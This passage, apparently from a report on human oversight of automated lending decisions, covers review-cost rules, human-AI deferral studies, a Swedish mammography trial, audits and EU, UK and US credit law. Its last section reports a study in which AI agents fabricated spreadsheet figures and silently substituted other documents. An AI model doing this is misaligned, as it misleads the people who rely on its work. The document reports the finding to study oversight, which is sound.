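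Explanations and responsibility don't depend on a slow decision either. The lender can send its reasons with the refusal. A named manager can answer for the rule the software applied and, unlike the officer who takes the call, can change it for everybody.

A later hearing misses the people who don't ask for it. If refused borrowers responded at the 40 per cent rate of the Robodebt trials, 120 of the 200 would go unheard, and they might include those least able to argue their case. The lender could reduce this problem by calling the borrowers itself.

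A later hearing is also a poor substitute for an earlier one when the decision takes something away. A refused borrower has usually lost only time, and the lender can still approve her. Robodebt's recipients could lose money before anyone listened to them, so they had a much stronger claim to a hearing first. So does a borrower whose house purchase will fall through tomorrow without the loan.

Finally, the officer who takes the call may already know that the software refused the applicant, and the experiments on wrong predictions suggest that knowing this will influence her. She could listen to the applicant and write down her own view before opening the recommendation. But she might then give the recommendation too little attention, as the veterinary radiologists did.

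## Which cases should go to a person?

A person should review a case when the likely improvement in the decision is worth more than her time. Under the German banks' yellow light, analysts instead review cases for which the software gives no clear recommendation, whether or not they will do any better than the software.

### The review rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs a lender $1,000 and a review costs $25. The lender should send a case to an officer when:

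(AI's error rate − error rate after review) × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose the AI makes the wrong decision for 8 per cent of self-employed applicants, and a review by an officer lowers this to 4 per cent. Each review then saves 0.04 × $1,000 = $40 on average, which is more than the $25 it costs, so the lender should review these applications. For salaried applicants, a review lowers the error rate from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent. That saves only $5, so the lender should automate these decisions, even though the officer would make slightly better ones. With these costs, a review is worthwhile only if it lowers the error rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. The error rate after review includes correct decisions that the officer reverses, so a review can also increase errors.

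The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the lender $800 in lost profit, and reviews prevent three such refusals per 100 cases. Each review then saves the lender an average of $24, slightly less than the review costs. If each wrongful refusal also costs the applicant $500, the combined saving rises to $39, which is more than the review costs. A lender that counts only its own losses will therefore review too few refusals. The applicant's wait should likewise count against a review. The rule concerns only accuracy, so a refused applicant may still deserve a hearing even when a review would cost more than it saves.

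### When staff time runs out

The rule assumes that the lender can buy as much review as it wants. If its officers are already at work and have limited time, it should rank cases by how much each minute of review saves. Suppose one officer has 55 minutes left today and five files in front of her:

| File | AI's error rate | After review | Saving | Minutes | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
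| Payslip doesn't match bank statement | 6% | 3% | $30 | 10 | $3.00 |
| Lawsuit that a call could explain | 12% | 3% | $90 | 45 | $2.00 |
| Self-employed applicant | 8% | 4% | $40 | 30 | $1.33 |
| Applicant with a salary | 3% | 2.5% | $5 | 30 | $0.17 |
| Applicant with no records to check | 40% | 40% | $0 | 30 | $0.00 |

She should take the payslip and the lawsuit, which together use up her time and save $120. If she started with the file the AI was most likely to get wrong, the applicant with no records, she would spend half an hour on it and save nothing. She would then have time only for the payslip, which saves $30.

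The AI and the officer are both close to guessing about the applicant with no records. Low confidence is a good reason to look for more information, perhaps by asking the applicant for another document, but it isn't enough reason to consult someone who has nothing to add.

The lender can also use the ranking to decide whether to hire another officer. The best file the current officer leaves undone would save $1.33 a minute, while an officer's time costs $25 per half hour, or about 83 cents a minute. If there are enough files like that one, hiring another officer would save more than it costs.

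### Machines that decline to answer

A simpler rule comes from pattern recognition. Under C. K. Chow's 1970 rejection rule, a machine declines to classify a case when its chance of error exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. With the figures above, the limit is 25/1,000, or 2.5 per cent, so the machine would refer the salaried applicants to the officer as well as the self-employed ones. That would be right if the officer never made mistakes, but the rule doesn't account for how well she does on different kinds of case.

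Later researchers, including David Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag in 2020, trained models to defer to a particular expert. Such a model learns from past cases and the expert's decisions on them, so it can specialise in the cases the expert tends to get wrong and leave her those she handles well.

Comparing the person and the AI case by case can help even when the AI is better on average. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5 per cent of the images and the AI on 4 per cent. The researchers trained one network to predict the doctors' errors and another to predict the AI's. They then let the AI decide the images where it had the greatest advantage and divided the doctors' time among the rest, so that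 each of those images got more opinions. The error rate fell to about 3.5 per cent.

Referring images to doctors based only on the AI's uncertainty also beat doctors and AI working separately, but by a smaller margin. Individual doctors were more reliable than the AI on only about 5 per cent of the images, so the extra opinions probably contributed much of the gain. Raghu and colleagues simulated all the referrals using diagnoses that doctors had already made, so no doctor worked through a batch of difficult images.

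A lender can also refer only part of a case to a person. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of about 3,400 scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and clarity. A language model assessed every aspect, and the researchers added human assessments only for aspects that mattered to the final score and where the AI's assessment left a lot of doubt about what a person would say. With 20 to 30 per cent of the human assessments, they predicted the final scores about as well as with all of them. Those scores came from human reviewers, so the result shows how to reproduce people's judgements with less human work, but not whether those judgements were right. Similarly, a loan officer could spend five minutes asking about a lawsuit without rereading the whole file.

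### Measuring what people do with a prediction

Applying the review rule requires knowing the error rate after review, which depends on how people respond to the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) propose a way to measure this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026. Two of them also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.

Their task was fact-checking. For each statement, the AI gives a probability *x* that it is true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), provided its probabilities are accurate. The researchers then measure *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the prediction *x*. The most accurate policy gives a statement to a person when:

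*V*(*x*) ≥ max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

To estimate *V*, they recruited 1,501 American adults in July 2024 and gave each of them 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, could search the internet and earned 35 cents for each right answer. Some points on the resulting curve are:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the prediction are right |
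|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its prediction was between 33 and 69 per cent, and worse outside that range. The AI should therefore decide the statements it predicts with fairly high confidence, and people should decide the rest.

A designer can use the same curve to predict how accurate people would be under any way of sharing or withholding the AI's predictions, without running a new experiment. Suppose the AI's prediction is 40 per cent for half the statements in a group and 74 per cent for the other half, but people learn only the average, 57 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people will be right 64 per cent of the time, just as they are when they see a prediction of 57 per cent for a single statement. Because the curve was also roughly bowl-shaped, people do at least as well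 on average with exact predictions as with averages, so hiding the AI's predictions from them does not improve accuracy.

In September 2024 the researchers tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements:

| Arrangement | Expected accuracy | Actual accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
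| People decide everything and see a rough, three-level prediction | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact prediction | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when fairly sure, people decide the rest without its prediction | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when fairly sure, people decide the rest and see its prediction | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

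*Times are averages over all statements, counting those that the AI decided as zero*

Selective automation was more accurate than the AI alone, which would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time, and more accurate than having people decide everything with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's prediction on the statements they still handled added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The AI was close to guessing on those statements, so its predictions were of little use. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and AI, which also cut human time by about two-thirds compared with people working alone.

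A better way of combining participants' answers with the AI's predictions would not have helped much either. The researchers calculated the best possible formula, and it reached 75.3 per cent.

Participants did worse than the AI on its confident predictions mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Statements they reported as definitely false were true 29 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points when people decided every case, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. The radiologists had the opposite problem, so training that helps one group of reviewers may do little for another.

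These participants were amateurs checking facts, and few had any private knowledge of those facts. A loan officer who can phone the applicant might beat the AI on a wider range of cases. The policy also treats every error as equally serious, which lenders can't do. The result is therefore better evidence for the method than for sending any particular share of cases to people.

### What happens when the AI improves

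Because *V* describes people, the researchers could reuse it with a newer AI, on the assumption that people would respond to its predictions in the same way. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 5,000 of the statements and calculated the best policy again:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Share of statements for people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| Gain over AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

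People would still review about one statement in seven, but they would hardly improve the overall result. The gain divided by the share of statements people review is about 5.1 percentage points per review with the older model and 2.9 with the newer one. If an error cost $1,000, the average review would save about $51 with the older model and $29 with the newer one, which is barely more than the $25 a review costs. Some reviews save less than the average, so a lender that counted the cost of review would refer even fewer cases than this policy does.

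The newer model is probably better than these figures suggest, because 12 of the 20 supposed errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a related idea in practice. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. In the AI group, one radiologist read scans that scored 9 or below, and two read those that scored 10. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening...*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the cancers missed in *Interval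 cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI sets the number of readers | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women called back for tests | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
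| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Fewer cancers appeared later, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents as fewer missed cancers, but chance could explain the difference. The data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial did meet its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20 per cent worse on this measure.

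Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were non-invasive, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The new procedure did not find more of the lowest-grade non-invasive cancers, so the extra cases are less likely to have been mostly harmless.

Radiologists probably found more cancers because the AI marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more and let them see its risk scores. Dropping the second reader lowered the workload, but it can't explain the extra cancers. The trial tested everything together, so it can't show how much each part contributed. It also measured workload by the number of readings, not the time they took.

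The radiologists were told to call back women whose scans the AI rated in the riskiest 1 per cent, unless the warning was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 39 per cent of these women. Without their judgement, there would have been many more false alarms.

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports using AI to decide where a second opinion is worthwhile, but doesn't show that the first reader is unnecessary. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing whether AI could replace both readers. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone found 98 per cent as many cancers as two radiologists, although radiologists still met to discuss the scans it flagged. MASAI also used a single AI product in one part of Sweden, where few women are called back to begin with. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists'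 *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomed another trial, EDITH, but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Errors the AI is sure about

If a lender refers only the AI's low-confidence cases to a loan officer, no officer will see the AI's high-confidence mistakes. For example, an applicant's file that wrongly includes another woman's lawsuits may look complete and lead to a confident refusal.

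Even with accurate probabilities, a lender that automates 8,000 decisions a day and expects 1 per cent of them to be wrong will give 80 people a day the wrong decision. Under the review rule, the lender accepts these errors because reviewing all 8,000 files would cost $200,000 and prevent at most $80,000 of losses. It can catch some of the errors more cheaply with checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as referring a file to a person whenever the date of birth on a court record differs from the one on the form.

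When the probabilities are inaccurate, the lender doesn't know how many errors it is accepting. Suppose the AI reports a 3 per cent error rate for a group, but the true rate is 10 per cent and an officer would lower it to 4 per cent. A review would save $60, but the lender will automate the group because it expects to save almost nothing. Raghu and colleagues note that neural networks are often poorly calibrated in this way.

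The usual remedy is to compare the AI's scores with known outcomes. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers sorted statements into 200 groups by the AI's raw score and replaced each score with the share of that group that was true. A lender could repeat this every few months to keep up with gradual changes, but that would be too slow for a sudden shock like the pandemic.

### Cases that look alike

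An error rate is an average over cases that look the same to whoever sets the rule. Suppose a lender has 100 self-employed applicants, and the error rate is 8 per cent for the AI alone and 4 per cent after an officer's review. Fifty of the applicants keep their accounts in software that the lender can read, and the AI gets only 2 per cent of these wrong. It gets 14 per cent of the other 50 wrong. The officer's error rate is 4 per cent for both groups.

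A manager who can't tell which applicants use the software should have the officer review all 100 cases. The lender then pays $2,500 for reviews and loses $4,000 to four errors, for a total of $6,500. A manager who can tell would automate the 50 cases that use the software and have the officer review the rest. The lender then pays $1,250 for reviews and loses $3,000 to one error among the automated cases and two among the reviewed ones, for a total of $4,250. The officer's good average over all 100 cases hid the fact that her reviews made decisions worse for applicants whose accounts the AI could read.

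*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical model of this problem, in which a person decides whether to hand a case to an AI that then acts without review. She sees only some features of each case and has to treat cases the same way if those features match. The AI sees other features, so it can't distinguish some cases that she could tell apart.

Greenwood and colleagues show that the AI with the best overall accuracy may be a poor choice when people decide which cases to delegate to it. Suppose people use a flight-booking program for holidays but never for business trips, because it can't take their employer's rules into account. Its designer should then improve it for holidays rather than business trips. If that changes when people use it, the designer should revise it again. Greenwood and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads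 to a design that small changes can't improve, though a very different one might be better. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general. They tested the process only in simulations, which assume that people always delegate sensibly given what they can see. For a lender, the simplest improvement is often to give the manager who writes the rule more information about where the AI does well.

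### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Selective automation also leaves officers with the harder files, which take longer. Suppose 60 per cent of files are easy and take 20 minutes each, and the rest take 45, so the average is 30. Automating all the easy files removes 60 per cent of the files but only 40 per cent of the work. If the lender then cuts staff by 60 per cent, the remaining officers will soon fall behind and a long queue will build up.

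The officer's error rate may change too. If 5 per cent of all applicants would default but 25 per cent of the referred ones would, an officer used to ordinary applicants may approve too many. After a year of difficult files, she may instead become suspicious of every applicant. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier research on dividing cases between people and AI mostly ignored such reactions. When their participants judged only referred statements without seeing individual predictions, the researchers told them that 57 per cent of these statements were true, compared with 65 per cent of all statements. A lender could similarly tell its officers how risky the referred applicants are as a group.

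The Swedish trial was designed to use this effect. Radiologists saw each scan's risk score so that they would look harder at high-risk scans and be less inclined to flag low-risk ones. They also kept reading ordinary scans, so they didn't lose their sense of what a healthy one looks like.

### Random audits

A lender can look for errors it is missing by sending a small random sample of automated decisions to an officer, however confident the AI was. Because the sample is random, its error rate is a fair estimate of the rate among all automated decisions. The sample has to include refusals, and the officer should record her own decision before she sees the AI's.

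If the lender audits 1 per cent of its 8,000 automated decisions a day, it will have checked 2,400 after 30 days. If the officers find 48 errors, the estimated error rate is 2 per cent, give or take about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably higher than the 1 per cent the lender expected. Smaller audits can be falsely reassuring. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, there is still about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of finding no errors in a sample of 300 decisions.

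Most audits fail the review rule. At $25 each, 80 audits cost $2,000 a day, and if each saves $5 by correcting errors, together they save only $400. The lender is paying the other $1,600 for information. A new fault that affects 1 per cent of its automated decisions would cost it $80,000 a day, so the audits pay for themselves if, once every 50 days, they help the lender end such a fault a day earlier.

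The lender can audit a larger share of some decisions than others, as long as it accounts for the different rates when it estimates total errors. Suppose it audits 1 per cent of small loans and 10 per cent of large ones, and finds five errors among the small loans and 12 among the large. Each error found in a small loan represents about 100 errors, and each one found in a large loan represents about 10. The estimated totals are therefore 500 errors in small loans and 120 in large ones, even though the audit found more errors in large loans.

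Audits of automated decisions can't show whether officers still improve decisions on the cases that go to them. To find that out, the lender needs to run the test described earlier, in which it follows the AI's recommendation in a random sample of the cases where the officer disagrees. It should repeat the test whenever it buys a better model.

The value of an audit depends on how well the officer can find out the truth. If she relies on the same records as the AI, she may agree with its mistake. She can settle whether a lawsuit belongs to the applicant with a phone call, but no audit can show whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

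## What human involvement does the law require in credit decisions?

In the EU and the UK, applicants refused a loan by software usually have the right to ask for a person to review the decision, even when the review costs the lender more than it saves. In the US, applicants can find out why the lender refused them, but no federal law entitles them to a human review. The law in all three places generally doesn't require a person to approve each consumer loan before the lender decides.

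### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads this right as a prohibition, so a lender can breach it even if nobody complains.

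There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The machine-first lender that refused the woman with the leaking roof within a minute could therefore have acted lawfully, as long as one of the exceptions applied and a person would review her case if she asked.

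Lawyers disagree about when automation is "necessary" for a contract, since banks lent money for centuries without it. In guidelines issued in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. But they accepted that a very large volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this by letting companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states seem to have agreed, because their first compromise text dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They were still negotiating the wider package on 27 May 2026, when they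 discussed a revised text described in Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Article 22 keeps its present wording unless the member states and the European Parliament agree to change it.

### When a score is already a decision

In the case that led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the German credit bureau Schufa argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it because it only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after Schufa gave it negative information about her. She asked Schufa what data it held about her and demanded that it erase data she thought were wrong. Schufa told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

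The court considered three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person significantly. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that Schufa's software produced the score by itself. The third condition depended on what banks did with the score, and the court relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases".

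The court concluded that a bureau's score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant credit. Its main reason was that OQ might otherwise be unable to get the score explained by either company. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not legally have made one, so OQ couldn't demand an explanation from it. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how the bureau calculated it.

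Some summaries leave out the condition that the lender must rely heavily on the score. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* (2023), for instance, reports that credit scoring is automated decision-making. Under the judgment, the same score could count as a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, but not at one that weighs it against much else. The CJEU took its account of how banks use the score from the referring court (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The banks that Züger and colleagues studied combine Schufa's score with a rating of their own, so that account may not fit all of them.

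The judgment doesn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a credit score before the score counts as the decision. One test is whether a loan officer can approve a loan when she has evidence the score doesn't take into account, such as proof that the applicant has settled a lawsuit. If she can't, the bureau has in effect made the decision. This test is better than counting how often officers' decisions match the score, because even a careful officer would refuse most people with a very low score if the score is a good one.

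The court did not ban Schufa's scores. It left the German court to decide whether a national law on scoring authorises them and contains the necessary safeguards, though the German court already had serious doubts.

### What the applicant can find out

People need to know why they were refused credit to contest the refusal effectively, so the GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court handling her case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

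The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, and complicated calculations don't excuse the company from explaining this. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. With the scorecard described earlier, the lender could tell the applicant that she scored 500, that she needed 507, and that she would have scored 540 without the lawsuit. She could then see that it was worth disputing the lawsuit but probably not worth seeking a small pay rise. A lender with a boosted-tree model could give the same kind of answer by changing one fact at a time and rerunning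 the model, although the effect of removing the lawsuit might depend on her other debts.

Companies that want to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with this requirement.

An expert for the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency. Such a list could show that a clear explanation is false. It would also contain other people's data, and the authority or court must weigh the protection of that data against her right to know.

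OQ complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the judgment in her case. CK won an enforceable order in October 2019 but was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

### The new Consumer Credit Directive

Article 22 gives applicants rights only when a decision is solely automated. In a collaborative workflow where a loan officer really makes the decision and no outside score determines it, the applicant doesn't get those rights. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, closes much of this gap. Its Article 18 applies whenever the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data, which covers nearly every modern lender, including one whose officer reads every file alongside a score.

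The consumer can then request human intervention from the lender. She can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about these rights. If it refuses her credit, it must inform her without delay and, if the assessment was automated, explain how to contest the result.

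These rights aren't limited to refusals, so a borrower who asked for €10,000 and got €4,000 could also request a review. But the article doesn't give her a right to the loan, and it sets no deadline for the review.

Article 18 also bars lenders from taking information from social networks or basing the assessment exclusively on someone's credit history. They may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay as agreed. If a lender discovers after signing that it assessed the borrower badly, it can't cancel the loan or worsen its terms, unless the borrower knowingly hid or falsified information.

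### Which countries apply it?

The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026. Unlike the GDPR, a directive has to become national law before a consumer can enforce it against a private bank. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to pass those laws, and most missed the deadline. In January 2026 the Commission began proceedings against 23 of the 27 (listed in BTA's *EC Calls on Bulgaria to Fully Transpose EU Directive on Credit Agreements*).

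On 1 October the Commission gave 16 member states two more months, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). These were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain. The other 11, which include Germany, Italy and Sweden, had apparently notified the Commission of complete laws by then.

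The Commission's list names countries that had not reported full transposition, but some of them may have passed most of the rules, so the list doesn't settle what their lenders must do. France was on the list, but Louanchi (2026), in *Crédit à la consommation*, reported that French borrowers would get new rules on 20 November. In Spain the new guarantees were not yet in force in early October, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026). Austria's new consumer credit law took effect on 20 November and also covers "buy now, pay later" offers, according to APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). Where a country has no such law yet, applicants can still rely on Article 22, but only against solely automated decisions.

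### The AI Act's duty of oversight

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Companies that build these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Lenders that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

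Someone who monitors results and can intervene may satisfy this duty, so a lender need not have every loan approved by hand. The duty was due to apply from August 2026. By March, the Council and the Parliament had adopted positions on postponing the deadline (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026), and the amended date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027.

Some lenders may fall outside the act because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The traffic lights in German banks could be software of this kind. A customer who gets a red light would still have her rights under the Consumer Credit Directive, which apply to automated processing whether or not it uses AI.

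### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules, which took effect in February 2026. A lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software decide alone, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. When a significant decision has no "meaningful human involvement", the lender must tell the applicant about it and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, the lender must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

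US law gives lenders the same duties when they refuse credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach the required score isn't specific enough. If the refusal relied on a credit bureau's report, she can also get a free copy and dispute any errors with the bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed revising the rules in November 2025, but the changes concern discrimination and would leave the duty to give reasons in place.

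| Law | When it applies | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision | Human intervention, a chance to respond and to contest, and an explanation |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The assessment involves automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review by the lender |
| AI Act | The lender uses AI to assess creditworthiness | Indirect protection through human oversight |
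| UK law since February 2026 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention, and a chance to respond and to contest |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender refuses credit, by any method | Specific reasons |

Knowing the correct reason for a refusal doesn't always help an applicant. If the woman with the leaking roof learns that the lender refused her loan because of the lawsuit, she has no error to correct, since the firm did sue her. In the EU or the UK she could explain to a person what happened, but in the US she could do so only if the lender were willing to listen.

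### Review before the decision or on request

A lender that wants to avoid Article 22 can put a person in front of every decision, while one that relies on an exception can wait until applicants ask. The difference in speed is large. Take the lone loan officer who completes two reviews an hour. If she has to review all 1.9 applications that arrive in an average hour, each applicant waits about ten working hours. Suppose instead that software decides everything at once and refuses 20 per cent. Even if every refused applicant asks for a review, only 0.38 files an hour reach the officer:

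mean turnaround time of a review = 1/(2 − 0.38) = 0.62 hours

That is 37 minutes, and the other 80 per cent don't wait at all. Contested files probably take longer than ordinary ones, but even if each took an hour, the average turnaround would be only 1.6 hours. Real reviews can be much slower when a lender assigns few people to them. The GDPR allows lenders a month to respond to a request, and two more if it is complicated.

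Like later hearings, reviews on request don't help people who never ask for them. People may be more likely to ask if they know the software made a mistake, but they can know this only if the lender explains its decision clearly. The clarity of the explanation therefore also affects how many mistakes reviews can correct.

They also do nothing about loans that the lender should have refused. Borrowers rarely complain about an approval, and under Article 18 the lender generally can't withdraw from the contract on the grounds that its own assessment was poor. A check before the decision is therefore more useful for doubtful approvals, especially large ones, and a review on request is more useful for refusals, which the lender can still reverse. A refusal that would make someone lose a house purchase the next day is an exception, for the reasons given in the discussion of hearings.

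### Reviewers who only approve

Critics of these laws expect lenders to comply by having staff sign off on automated decisions without really reviewing them. An officer who confirms a hundred refusals a day may take those decisions outside Article 22 without helping any applicant. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He proposed that institutions should have to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

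Regulators and courts have partly answered this question by disregarding human involvement that has no real influence. The data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines require more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. By this standard, front-desk staff who have to follow a red light don't count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had cut off several drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found it had not shown that their role was more than symbolic.

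These tests deal better with reviewers who lack power than with those who have it but don't use it. The radiologists in the experiment described earlier were qualified, had the X-ray and were free to disagree with the AI, but they still combined its predictions badly with their own judgement. A lender could pass the legal test with officers who have full authority and open every file, but accept almost every mistake the system makes.

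A regulator could detect this by asking lenders to plant errors. A lender could add 50 files with known faults, such as a lawsuit against a different woman with the applicant's name, to its officers' ordinary work and keep the decisions on those files from taking effect. If the officers catch 45, their review plainly has an effect, but if they catch five, the lender has little basis for calling it meaningful, however many forms they signed. The lender would also have to count how often officers reverse correct decisions, because an officer who overrode everything would catch all 50.

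## What is left for people when AI agents carry out whole tasks?

A scoring model produces one number for each application, whereas an AI agent works towards a goal in many steps, choosing each one after seeing the result of the last. Given the application from the woman with the leaking roof, an agent might download her bank statements, find the lawsuit, look up the court record, email her for proof of the settlement, recalculate her risk and prepare an offer. It could therefore collect some of the soft information that has so far been the loan officer's main advantage.

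A person can approve each step, check the finished file, or only set the goal and leave the rest to the agent. Approving each step means 20 interruptions for a task with 20 steps. Checking only the finished file is quicker, but by then mistakes may have piled up. If each step goes right 98 per cent of the time and nothing corrects an earlier mistake, the chance of a faultless file is:

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

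One file in three would contain a mistake. Agents can notice and repair some of their own errors, so the real share may be lower. A lender could also have an officer approve only the steps that are hard to undo, such as paying out the $10,000.

### Sixteen tasks done by people and by agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared 48 freelance professionals with four agent set-ups on the same 16 tasks. The tasks, such as checking attendance records and designing a logo, covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. Three people did each task while software recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks.

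On tasks that both people and agents completed, agents took 88.3 per cent less time. People charged an average of $24.79 a task, while the two agent set-ups whose cost the researchers could estimate came to $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's, and some of their failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given, so it searched the web and used different ones. If an agent made up a loan applicant's income in the same way, the loan officer would have to check the original payslips to find out.

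The professionals could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their workflows involved AI. People who used it for single steps, such as getting ideas for a design, worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who used no AI. People who handed over the whole task worked 17.7 per cent slower, because they spent so long checking and correcting the results.

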